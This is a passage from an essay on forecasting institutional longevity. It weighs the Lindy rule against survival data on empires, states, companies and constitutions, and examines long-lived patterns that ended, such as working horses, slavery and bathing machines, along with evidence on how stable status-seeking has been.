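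Shorter-lived forms of power seem to follow a similar pattern. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. The chance that a reign would end in a given year therefore did not depend on how long it had already lasted.

The class a forecaster puts an institution in can therefore matter more than the institution's age. The table gives the chance of lasting another 50 years under three assumptions: the Lindy estimate, the average lifetime of Ciliberti's empires, and a half-life of 10.5 years for companies.

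| Present age | Lindy estimate (α = 1) | Constant rate, empires | Constant rate, public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17% | 85% | 4% |
| 50 years | 50% | 85% | 4% |
| 250 years | 83% | 85% | 4% |
| 1,000 years | 95% | 85% | 4% |

The Lindy estimate nearly matches the empire figure for something 250 years old, such as the United States, but only because 250 years is close to the average lifetime of an empire. The estimate is far too low for young empires and too high for very old ones. For companies, it is too high at every age in the table.

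### Where risk rises with age: premodern states

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This is stronger evidence against the Lindy rule than a constant risk would be. They suggest possible reasons for the rise, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population.

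This is still much milder than ageing in people, whose risk of death doubles about every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes. The main sample was 324 states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the researchers found the same pattern in Seshat, a separate database of 291 polities that archaeologists curate.

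The dates may partly explain why they found a rise when Arbesman and Ciliberti found a flat line. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp and a colleague compiled the larger database behind the main sample. They took start and end dates from common expert opinion, and these dates do not all mark the same sort of event. An "end" might be a complete collapse, a change of dynasty, or a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately but treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as a single entity that lasted over a thousand years. In Arbesman's data, Rome starts around the year 0 and lasts 400 years.

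Two more of Kemp's decisions may have biased his results against the Lindy effect. He required a state to have institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler. This would tend to leave out conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, and so make young states look safer than they were. He also left out 30 polities whose status or dates were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, which are two of the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

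Kemp mentions one study that points the other way. It covered 22 Chinese dynasties and found a power law, the family of curves that includes the Pareto distribution. But with only 22 cases, it is hard to tell one long-tailed curve from another.

The larger studies disagree about the risk of a state ending in its first two centuries, but they agree that after that, age makes little difference. A state that has lasted 600 years is about as likely to end in the next decade as one that has lasted 300. A forecaster has to choose whether to give a young state the same risk as an older one or a lower risk, but either gives it much better prospects than the Lindy estimate does.

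### Where risk falls with age: constitutions, marriages and Wikipedia

Constitutions come closer to what the Lindy rule predicts. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every written constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. They counted a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing constitution's amendment procedure, and as a replacement otherwise. By this test, the United States replaced the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, even though the delegates had come to Philadelphia to revise them.

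Half of all constitutions had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. The risk of ending peaked at about ten and thirty-five years, and constitutions did not seem to stabilise until they were nearly 50. Even so, Elkins and colleagues concluded that the risk generally fell with age.

I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes a later estimate from the same researchers' book. Here the hazard rate has a single peak at age 15, when 27 constitutions in 1,000 end each year, and falls to 20 in 1,000 by age 50. (The two accounts do not fit together perfectly. If the rate never exceeded 27 in 1,000, over 60% of constitutions would reach age 18, instead of half. The shape of the curve is probably more reliable than its level.)

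This is a weak Lindy effect. On a Pareto curve, an annual rate of 27 in 1,000 at age 15 would fall to 8 in 1,000 by age 50. If the rate instead stays at 20 in 1,000 from age 50 on, a 50-year-old constitution has a 37% chance of reaching 100, compared with 50% on the Lindy estimate.

Other facts about a constitution, such as how easy it is to amend, are much more useful than its age for predicting whether it will last. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, while one that is fairly hard to amend has a 13% chance.

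Constitutions have also become shorter-lived, lasting 21 years on average up to the First World War and only 12 years since. This decline remained after Elkins and colleagues controlled for wars, coups and the other causes in their model. An accurate survival curve drawn in 1914 would therefore have overestimated how long constitutions would last over the following century.

I-CONnect compares these figures with divorce in Norway, where only about 1 couple in 1,000 divorces in each of the first one or two years. Among couples who married in 1980, the rate peaked at 22 in 1,000 in the sixth year and then gradually declined. This complicates Monton and Kierland's example of the long-married couple and the recently married one, because newlyweds are the least likely to divorce in the coming year. Their prospects look worse only over a longer period, which includes the years when divorce is most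 common.

The clearest Lindy effect among these studies comes from online content. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) tracked facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and counted a fact as ended when a later revision gave a meaningfully different value. Karhade sorted the facts into groups that changed in similar ways and fitted a Weibull curve to each group. Every group had a κ below 1, meaning that the longer a fact had stood, the less likely an editor was to replace it.

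Karhade found the same in nine out of ten groups of medical facts. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which became more likely to change with time. But the patient records came from a simulator, so the result reflects the simulator's rules rather than actual medicine.

The Wikipedia result is unsurprising, because other editors probably catch many bad entries early, and some of the remaining entries, such as dates of birth, should not need to change. Forecasters can therefore reasonably use age to rank such facts by how soon they will need checking.

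### Sturdy and fragile members in the same class

In the example of taverns on good and bad corners, the group's hazard rate fell even though no individual tavern's risk changed. The same can happen in real data.

Constitutions lasted 12.4 years on average in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Suppose a group starts with equal numbers from each region, and each region has a constant hazard rate that matches its average. At age 15, the combined rate would be 4.7% a year. By age 50, nearly all the survivors would be Western European, and the rate would have fallen to 3.5%. This drop of about a quarter is proportionally the same as the drop from 27 to 20 in 1,000 in the researchers' estimate. A mixture of regions could therefore produce the whole decline without any constitution becoming more secure, though this does not prove that it did. Elkins and colleagues also suggest that people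 may grow attached to an old constitution and become readier to defend it.

Communes are another likely case. In 2003, the anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler compared 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States and found that the religious ones generally outlasted the secular ones. Among the religious communes, but not the secular ones, those that demanded more sacrifices of their members tended to last longer. If we knew only that a commune had lasted forty years, we should expect it to last longer from now on than a new one, partly because it is probably religious. If we already knew that it was religious, its age would change our estimate less.

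Ord notes that inspecting each member closely, or running repeated experiments on a single one, would help to distinguish such a mixture from a class whose members really do grow more secure. Researchers can't rerun a country's history, but they can divide the class into more and more similar groups and check whether the hazard rate still falls with age within each. Daepp and colleagues did something like this for companies and found that the rate stayed roughly constant within sectors and within groups that had entered the market in the same year.

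Empires surely differed in how sturdy they were, and by the same reasoning, this alone would have made their combined rate of ending fall with age. If the rate stayed flat, something probably offset that fall, such as individual empires becoming more fragile as they aged. The finding for empires would then be closer to the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found for states.

### Institutions missing from the records

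A list of surviving institutions, such as the Catholic Church, the University of Oxford and a Japanese inn, cannot show that old institutions are safe, because it leaves out those that were once just as old and have since gone. This error is called *survivorship bias*, and people who argue that old institutions last often start from such a list. Similarly, if the 19 British companies that lasted 70 years all had cautious managers, that would not show that caution helped them survive, because many of the other 1,494 may have had cautious managers too.

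Datasets can have the same fault. Almost no companies die in the first 20 years of the Compustat records, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years, although real companies did die sooner than that. The compilers probably filled in the early decades later, using companies that still existed. Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the years from 1975 onwards, and the half-life changed by less than two years, so the fault does not seem to have affected their conclusion much.

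Gaps in the records can also hide a Lindy effect. A kingdom that lasted three years in the second millennium BCE may have left no inscriptions, so historians may never learn of it. If many such kingdoms are missing, young states will seem to have ended less often than they did, and a hazard rate that fell with age will look flat or even seem to rise. This is a reason to be cautious about the results for ancient states, but a weaker objection to the results for constitutions. Constitutions are public documents, so Elkins and colleagues could find even those that lasted only a year or two.

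### Why nobody can do this for human nature

None of these datasets covers the patterns that people most want to forecast, such as the pursuit of status or human nature in general. Kemp chose to study states partly because "society" and "civilisation" have few accepted definitions, and their start and end dates are even harder to agree on. "Human nature" is harder still to define and date, because scholars disagree about what belongs to it and nobody can say when it began or what would count as its end.

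Even if they did agree, there would still be only one human species to observe, and its nature has not yet ended. A survival curve needs many cases, some of which have ended at known ages, so the forecaster has to rely instead on a formula such as Gott's or Laplace's and its assumptions.

A researcher could instead date narrower practices, such as duelling or inherited titles, and compare how long they lasted in different countries. The resulting survival curves would be useful, but they would not show how long competition for status lasts, because people can compete for status without duels or titles.

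The phrase "human nature" also involves a kind of survivorship bias. We tend to call a behaviour part of human nature because we find it in nearly every known society, past and present. If people had given up some once-universal behaviour ten thousand years ago, we would probably not count it as human nature today, and might not know that it had ever existed. The fact that all the behaviours we call human nature have survived is therefore not evidence that they are durable, because we would not have called them that if they had disappeared.

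## Finding what kept a pattern going: old practices that ended quickly

The reason an institution has lasted can matter more than its age when predicting whether it will persist, but survival records show only how often institutions of its kind have ended.

A *supporting condition* is something a pattern needed in order to last, such as the traffic past a tavern on a main road. A *new hazard* is something that could end the pattern but was absent while it lasted, such as a bypass. A century of trade is good evidence that the tavern can withstand bad harvests and rival taverns, because it has faced those before, but no evidence that it can withstand a bypass. So before relying on a pattern's age, a forecaster has to work out what has kept it going and whether that will continue.

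The patterns in the table all lasted a long time before they ended. The ages are rough, and are measured from the practice's first use anywhere rather than its first use in the country named.

| Pattern | Eve of the change | Age then | Lindy estimate: even odds of lasting until | Largely gone by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working horses (United States) | 1915 | 4,100 years | 6000 | 1960 |
| Most people farm (industrial countries) | 1750 | 10,000 years | 11,750 | 1950 |
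| Large families (England and Wales) | 1870 | 10,000 years | 11,870 | 1930s |
| Legal slavery (worldwide) | 1763 | 4,000 years | 5760 | 1981 |
| Bathing machines (Britain) | 1900 | 165 years | 2065 | 1940s |

### The working horse

The starting date in the table comes from Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024), *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*. Archaeologists still dispute the date, as *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* explains, and *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* mentions signs of bridling and milking at Botai in Central Asia around 3500 BCE. The dispute hardly affects the forecast. Under the Pareto formula with α = 1, counting from Botai raises the chance of lasting another 50 years from 98.8% to 99.1%.

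By 1900 the horse had also survived a century and a half of mechanisation. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, collects failed predictions of its decline. A horse towing a boat on a canal could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some people in the 18th century expected canals to reduce the need for horses. Cheaper transport instead led people to send far more goods. In 1831 the owner of an English coach service foresaw "annihilation" by the railways, and on some routes this prediction was right. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

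This record was a very poor guide to whether horses would survive new machines. Horses had lasted because no other source of pulling power was as cheap for general work. Locomotives could replace them only where there were rails, but tractors and lorries could eventually go nearly everywhere a horse could.

According to *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, the number of horses on American farms peaked at 21.4 million at the start of 1915 and then fell for 29 years in a row. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives a combined total of almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. Its figures imply that the decline sped up, from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year in the 1950s.

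A 1943 study from the American South, cited by Csorba, found that using a tractor instead of mules for certain jobs cut operating costs per acre by up to half. Horses and mules lasted longest where the conditions that had favoured them remained. The south-eastern states' share of these animals rose from 17% in 1920 to 38% by 1958, because labour there was fairly cheap and many cotton and tobacco plots were too small to pay for a tractor.

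Farmers did not keep their horses even for the work that horses did least badly compared with tractors. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why with an invented example. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor is free to haul another ten ton-miles. But if the owner earns less from that haulage than it costs to keep the horse, the owner is better off without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep and probably slowed their decline, but feed was only part of the cost.

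A forecaster in 1915 could have known that farmers kept horses for their pulling power and that tractors were already on sale. It would have been harder to judge how far tractors would improve. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses, and a sales booklet from that year assured farmers that some horses would always be needed for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

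### The farming majority

Farming was the first section's example of an ancient pattern that ended. Most people farmed because a farming family produced only a little more food than it ate, so a country could not feed many people who did other work. Better crops, machinery and transport removed that condition. In the United States, about three-quarters of workers farmed in 1800, about two-fifths in 1900 and about 2% in 2000.

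People also needed other work to go to. Csorba notes that jobs off the farm had been speeding up the merging of small farms since about 1940, and that many people who still ran small farms without tractors had full-time jobs elsewhere. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, mostly in poor countries where output per farmer is low and other jobs are scarce, as we should expect if people leave farming when output per farmer rises and other work is available.

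There were signs of the change by 1750. Fewer than half of workers in England and the Dutch Republic were farming, by most historians' estimates, and England was exporting grain. Someone who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that most people must always work the land, but no good basis for predicting how quickly other countries would follow.

### Large families

Women in England and Wales had nearly five children on average in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. The world average has fallen from about five in the 1960s to under two and a half. Iran's average fell from over six in the early 1980s to about two roughly twenty years later.

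The conditions that supported large families are harder to name, even in hindsight. Many children died young, so parents who wanted two or three adult children needed more births. Children worked, contraception was unreliable, and few women had schooling or paid work that a large family would interrupt. All of these conditions have changed, and researchers still disagree about which changes mattered most.

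The simplest explanation, that parents had fewer children because more of them survived, fits the timing poorly. Infant mortality in England hardly fell until about 1900, a generation after births began to decline. Princeton's European Fertility Project compared hundreds of European provinces and found that births started to fall at very different levels of income, literacy and child mortality. Neighbouring provinces that shared a language often changed at about the same time, which suggests that ideas about family size spread from one couple to another.

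So a forecaster in 1870 who thought infant deaths kept families large would have expected large families to continue. France would have been a better guide, because couples there had been having fewer children since the late 18th century, before the country had much industry.

### Legal slavery

Technology did not end slavery and may have prolonged it. The cotton gin, a machine for separating cotton fibre from seed, greatly increased American planters' demand for enslaved workers after 1793.

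The oldest surviving laws about slaves come from Mesopotamia and date from about 2100 BCE. In the early 1760s, Adam Smith lectured in Glasgow on why slavery had lasted, and Garrett (2025) reconstructs his answer in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*. Smith believed that free workers were cheaper in the end, so he had to explain why owners still kept slaves. He thought it was partly because people love to domineer and dislike having to bargain with those they consider inferior. Custom also made slavery seem normal, and owners had little sympathy for people so far below them in wealth and rank. Slaves made up most of a planter's wealth, and planters could use that wealth to influence politics.

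Smith concluded that slavery had "hardly any possibility of being abolished". He thought no ruler was strong enough to take so much property from the owners, who would start a general insurrection. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* adds that Smith expected growing wealth to bring more slavery, because a rich society can afford more slaves.

Slavery had been legal for about four thousand years when Smith lectured, and it was gone from the Americas 125 years later. Vermont's 1777 constitution banned adult slavery. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted in 1791 and won their freedom. Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery by law.

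This is an awkward case for the method recommended here, because Smith did look for the supporting conditions and identified several correctly, but he treated them as permanent. West Indian planters had great influence in London, but most British voters owned no slaves, and Parliament eventually bought the owners out for £20 million. The insurrection Smith expected did happen in the United States, where eleven states seceded to protect slavery and lost the war. Sympathy changed too, partly because formerly enslaved writers such as Ottobah Cugoano, whom Garrett also discusses, argued publicly against the trade.

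Slavery had not become unprofitable either. Smith acknowledged that West Indian sugar plantations generally made much greater profits than any other cultivation known in Europe or America. Slavery was still profitable in the American South in 1860, so a forecaster who looked only at costs would not have predicted its end.

Smith had some of the evidence against the forecast. Slavery had already disappeared from most of western Europe. *The Wealth of Nations* mentions that the Quakers of Pennsylvania had resolved to free their slaves, but explains this away by saying they could not have owned many. Smith also doubted that Scotland's coal miners, whom the law bound to their pits, would ever be free. Parliament began to free them in 1775, a year before the book came out.

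The end of legal slavery did not end forced labour. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Someone in 1763 would have been right to predict that people would still be forcing others to work, but wrong to predict that courts would still enforce ownership of human beings.

### The bathing machine

A change in manners alone can end an institution. A bathing machine was a changing hut on wheels that carried a bather into the sea. Ferry's *The remarkable tale of the bathing machine* traces the earliest known picture of one to Scarborough in 1735, when doctors were prescribing dips in salt water.

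By the middle of the 19th century, most people went to the seaside for pleasure, so bathing machines had largely lost their medical purpose. But they were more common than ever, because Victorians thought they were the only decent way to enter the sea. Local bye-laws set the distance between men's and women's machines, and bathers could not change on the beach. After 1900, councils relaxed the rules that kept the sexes apart. By the First World War, men and women could bathe together, and many machines now stayed in one place on the sand. By 1945, owners had scrapped or converted thousands of them.

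Ferry says that purpose-built beach huts, which first appeared at Felixstowe in the 1880s, eventually made bathing machines obsolete. But a machine took bathers into the water unseen, while people using a hut had to cross the sand in their bathing costumes. Huts could replace machines only once people no longer minded this, so the change in manners was probably the more important cause.

The case also shows that what starts an institution may differ from what keeps it going. A forecaster in 1850 who knew that bathing machines began as medical equipment might have expected them to vanish with the medical fashion, and would have been half a century too early. The Blake family of Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, took the wheels off its machines, cut them in half and now rents them out as beach huts.

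### When copying tradition pays

Evolutionary anthropologists have a theory that explains both why old practices are often worth keeping and why they can fail. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) presents a simple version. Each person chooses once between two actions, such as planting early and planting late. The action that suits the current environment brings a gain of b, and the other brings a loss of b. "Traditionalists" copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else finds out which action is right, but this reduces their gain by c, a deduction that traditionalists avoid. Each generation has a probability s of a shock, after which the two actions are equally likely to be right.

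A traditionalist does well if the person they copied had checked, or had copied someone who had checked, and so on, provided there has been no shock since the checking. As more people copy, the last check tends to lie further back, and copying becomes less reliable. The share of traditionalists settles at the level where copying and checking pay equally well, which is

(c − s × b) / (c × (1 − s))

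If s, the chance that a shock hits a given generation, is greater than c/b, nobody copies. If b is 10 and c is 4, traditionalists make up 83% of the population when shocks hit one generation in ten on average, 63% when they hit one in five, and 0% when they hit two in five.

The model also shows how quickly people abandon a practice that no longer works. After a shock, people who check whether the practice still works switch immediately, while traditionalists switch only if they copy someone who has switched. If x is the share of traditionalists, the share of people who have switched after g generations is 1 − x^g. With 83% traditionalists, it takes four generations for at least half of the population to switch, and with 63% it takes two. A practice can therefore last several decades after the condition that supported it has gone. The reason for a custom may have been important even if the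 custom is still common fifty years after that reason has gone.

Giuliano and Nunn's example of a useful tradition is the Latin American practice of boiling maize with limestone or ash. Cooks did this without knowing that it prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin. This supports Taleb's advice not to expect a practice to stop merely because its purpose is unclear. But people needed the practice because they lived mainly on maize. With a more varied diet, they could give it up safely, however old it was.

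In more elaborate models, change also makes old information less valuable. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* explains that individuals do better not to copy others if the environment changes too quickly, and it includes shifts in technology among such changes. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, simulated learners give less weight to others' behaviour and age as their environment becomes more variable. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that frequent change can favour copying the young. In its model of an environment that varies over time, no conditions clearly favoured copying the old, even though the old had survived longer.

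### Testing the theory against 1,400 years of climate

Giuliano and Nunn asked whether people whose ancestors lived through more environmental change care less about tradition today. They took reconstructed temperatures from 500 to 1900, divided the period into seventy 20-year generations, and measured how much the average temperature varied from one generation to the next in each part of the world. They then matched these figures to the places where ethnic groups lived before industrialisation, and used the languages people speak today to estimate an average for each country's population.

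The World Values Survey asks people how much they resemble someone who considers tradition important, on a six-point scale. Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more ancestral climate variability went with a score 0.20 points lower, after Giuliano and Nunn controlled for income, distance from the equator and some historical differences. That is 36% of a standard deviation of the country averages. Among individuals from different ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was 0.08 points, or about 5% of a standard deviation. (The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because individuals differ from one another much more than country averages do.)

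In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, each extra ten percentage points of women's labour-force participation in 1970 went with 6.6 extra points in 2012. In the country with the least stable ancestral climate, the 1970 figure had almost no predictive value. Polygamy and cousin marriage were also less persistent where ancestral climates had varied more. About a third of married daughters of immigrants to the United States had a husband from the same background, and that share was 4.4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional variability in ancestral climate.

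Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) challenged part of this evidence in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*. They compared the article's descriptions of its individual-level analyses with the code and found 26 coding mistakes. For example, the data recorded children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses had not asked about them. After they corrected what the available data allowed, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The results on which language immigrants' descendants speak at home weakened most, and the marriage results changed less.

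Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, reply that their tables are correct, that their original samples are the more natural ones, and that their conclusions do not depend on the choice of samples.

Bertoli and colleagues did not test the cross-country results, so those results still stand. But countries differ in many ways, and before any controls, ancestral climate accounts for only about 15% of the variation in their attachment to tradition. The evidence modestly supports the idea that people hold on to tradition more where the past has been a good guide. It concerns attachment to tradition in general, so it cannot be used to predict when a particular custom will end.

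### Were these cases picked in hindsight?

This section covers horses, farming, large families and slavery because they ended. Someone could instead fill a section with old patterns that survived industrialisation, and conclude that age is an excellent guide to what will last.

The Lindy rule allows for some old patterns to end quickly. By the Pareto formula with α = 1, a pattern aged 4,000 years has about a 5% chance of ending within the next 200. If there were a hundred such patterns in 1760, we should expect about five to have ended by 1960, so the four endings described above would not be surprising. If there were only ten, the chance of four or more endings would be about one in a thousand. Nobody has listed these patterns, and the length of the list would depend on how finely one divided human life into separate patterns.

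That calculation also assumes that patterns end independently of one another. Industrialisation helped to end the farming majority, large families and the working horse within a couple of centuries, so these are not really separate draws. If one change can remove the supports of many patterns at once, long quiet periods will make all of them look safer than they are. (A later section asks which supports AI may remove.)

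Marriage, organised religion and universities are among the best examples of institutions that survived, but all three changed a good deal. In England, a wife's property passed largely into her husband's control until the reforms of 1870 and 1882. Divorce was rare, and nearly all children had married parents. About half of births in England and Wales now take place outside marriage, and same-sex couples can marry. English churches lost their central role in recording births in 1837, and the state began to provide schools in 1870. Universities mainly trained clergymen, lawyers and physicians until the 19th century, when they took up scientific research and began to admit women. They now teach a large share of young adults in rich countries. A forecast that these institutions would survive would have been correct, but of little help in predicting what they would be like.

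These survivals are easy to explain now. Factories took over making cloth and other household goods, but they did not raise children, so couples still had a reason to marry. Industry needed more engineers and doctors, and universities could train them. Religion offered company and comfort as well as an account of the natural world.

The record suggests that people in 1800 would have struggled to identify these supports. The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought that theology belonged to an early stage of human thought and would give way to science. He later founded a "Religion of Humanity" with its own priests and sacraments, which suggests that religion did more than explain nature. Universities seemed even less likely to survive. France's revolutionary government had abolished the country's universities in 1793, and more than a dozen German ones closed over the next quarter of a century.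 A forecaster in 1800 might well have listed universities, but not slavery, among the institutions that were dying out.

A forecaster can look for places where a condition thought to sustain a practice has already gone. In 1800, many labourers in London had no farm, workshop or property to share or pass on, yet they still married, so marriage evidently did not depend on those things alone. England had prospered with only a minority of its people farming, French couples had begun to have fewer children, and Quaker slave owners in Pennsylvania had given up their slaves. People knew, or could have known, all of this well before these changes spread more widely.

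Early cases can also mislead, because a pattern can stop in one place while the need for it remains. The empty coach road between Liverpool and Manchester seemed to show that the horse was finished, but goods still had to travel beyond the railway station. The horse was in real danger only when a machine could do its work away from the rails. The closure of the French universities seemed to show that the university was finished as an institution, but France still needed doctors and lawyers, so it soon set up new schools and faculties to train them.

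## How stable status-seeking and social rank have been

The pursuit of status may be the old pattern that people most often expect to outlast new technology. "There will always be status" can mean that people everywhere want status, that every society ranks its members, or that the same families stay near the top. These claims are largely independent. Monks who own nothing may still compete for their abbot's good opinion, and a country can keep its titles while the families who hold them change. The patterns also differ in age and in the kind of evidence that bears on them, so a forecaster has to judge each claim separately.

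### Do people everywhere want status?

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown published the best-known list of features found in every society that ethnographers have described. Brown was not enthusiastic about the idea at first. In "Human Universals (1991)", a 2017 retrospective on the book for the website Literary Universals, Brown recalls losing a bet against a colleague, Donald Symons, who held that some sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal.

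The list of human universals includes inequalities of prestige, and distinguishes the status people are born with from the status they achieve. This shows that people differ in prestige everywhere, but not that they want it everywhere, because the list mostly covers what ethnographers could see and hear, and leaves out mental traits that only theory or experiment would reveal. Brown (2000), in *Human universals and their implications*, attributes some universals to evolved psychology, some to inventions that spread very early, and some to experiences that all people share. A universal of the last kind could disappear if people stopped sharing the experience that produced it.

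Psychologists have tested the desire more directly. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. By this definition, a supervisor who got the job through nepotism may have plenty of power but very little status.

They call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria:

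- Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, not just passing moods.
- It drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
- People want the thing for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else.
- It appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They report that people with higher status were consistently happier in studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. Another study found that as business students moved into their first jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their standing among their peers. In the broadest study, a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected was associated with greater well-being in every region.

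Critics mostly dispute the third criterion. The psychologist Mark Leary and others think people may seek respect because they want to be accepted and liked. Anderson and colleagues reply that status still predicts well-being after researchers control for how accepted people feel. In one experiment, people imagined meeting someone with very high or very low standing. This changed how satisfied they felt with their lives, but not how accepted they felt.

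The case that status-seeking is stable is fairly good, though the 123-country survey supports it less than its size suggests. The survey asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Pride is an imperfect measure of status, because people can be proud of something nobody else has seen, such as a garden. Cheerful people may also notice respect more. The survey covered only people alive in the 21st century, so it cannot show how old the desire for status is.

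It also matters whether people want respect, which everyone in a village could have, or more respect than others get, which they could not all have. *Striving for superiority* describes a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had equal status. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues cite several income studies in which people were less satisfied with their lives if their neighbours earned more than they did. If this holds generally, no amount of wealth or courtesy would satisfy everyone's desire for status.

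Anderson and colleagues think the desire for status probably evolved, but that present conditions would produce it anyway, because high status brings influence, attention and better access to scarce things. How much each contributes matters for forecasting, because an evolved desire could last long after status stopped bringing these benefits, while a learned desire might fade within a few generations.

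### Does every society rank its members?

Until about 12,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and many of the hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied have no chiefs, nobles or commoners. If our ancestors had none either, status might have mattered little for most of human evolution.

von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, tested this by asking whether men with higher status had more reproductive success, and whether the link was weaker among foragers. They combined 288 results from 46 studies. The overall correlation was 0.19, and it hardly varied with how people got their food: 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tended gardens, and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, but only 15 results covered them.

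So status seems to have helped men reproduce well before farming, which makes it more plausible that the desire for it is ancient. But the effect is modest. A correlation of 0.19 means status accounts for under 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give a correlation of 0.80 for males of other primate species.

This evidence does not show that every society has ranks, although people sometimes cite it for that claim, because many of the results use height, strength, hunting skill or wealth to stand for status. A finding that better hunters have more children shows that hunters differ in skill and benefit from it, but the best hunter may still have no authority over anyone.

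The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected evidence that many small societies prevent such obedience. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and earlier work, he described how members of these groups criticise, laugh at or ignore a man who starts giving orders. If the man persists, they may move away from him or expel him, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the members combine to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

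The !Kung of the Kalahari are the classic case of a people who discourage hunters from claiming high status. Jaeggi explains in *Status drives men's reproductive success across non-industrial world* (2016), a press summary of the research, that !Kung hunters may not brag about their success. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived with them in the 1960s, bought a huge ox as a Christmas gift and was baffled when everyone complained that it was thin. They treated their own hunters the same way. One man told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so the others call his meat worthless.

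Boehm's evidence counts against the idea that social rank is universal, but it supports the idea that the desire for status is. People would hardly need to mock successful hunters if the hunters did not want higher status. The mockery does not eliminate differences in respect either. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that the best hunters in such groups still attract more allies and more people to share food with.

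Whether every society has ranks therefore depends on what counts as a rank. No clear exception is known if a rank only requires that people respect some members more than others. But if ranks must be recognised positions that carry authority or privileges, many foraging societies are exceptions, and some survived into the 20th century.

Formal ranks also appear to need certain conditions. A minority of foragers did have chiefs, including peoples on the west coast of North America who lived in dense, settled communities. In western North America, some men could marry several wives where families privately owned the best fishing sites on the rivers. A fishing site is something a family can defend and pass on, and people who depend on one cannot easily walk away from whoever controls it. Nomads who dislike a bossy neighbour can camp somewhere else. (Today's foragers may be an imperfect guide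 to the distant past, since farmers have taken much of the richest land, and some ancient foragers may have been less equal.)

### Clark's surname method

The best-known evidence for the claim that the same families stay near the top comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Tracing thousands of families over centuries is very hard, so Clark follows surnames, which children in England have usually taken from their fathers since the Middle Ages. He asks how long it takes an elite surname to become ordinary.

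Clark and Cummins (2014), in *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, use the student lists of Oxford and Cambridge, which were England's only universities until 1832. For the modern period, they start with rare surnames found on those lists between 1800 and 1829. For each later 30-year generation, they divide the surnames' share of students by their share of the population. An average surname scores 1, and an elite one scores higher. They then find the rate of decline that best fits the scores.

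This rate, b, is the average fraction of a family's advantage that passes to the next generation. From 1830 to 2012, b was 0.73. The rare surnames were still over-represented after 150 years, and their over-representation did not decline faster when the state began to pay for schools and universities. For medieval surnames taken from places, such as those ending in "-ton" or "-bury", b was 0.83. Around 1300 these names were five times as common at the universities as in the population, and they did not come within 10% of their expected share until the late 19th century.

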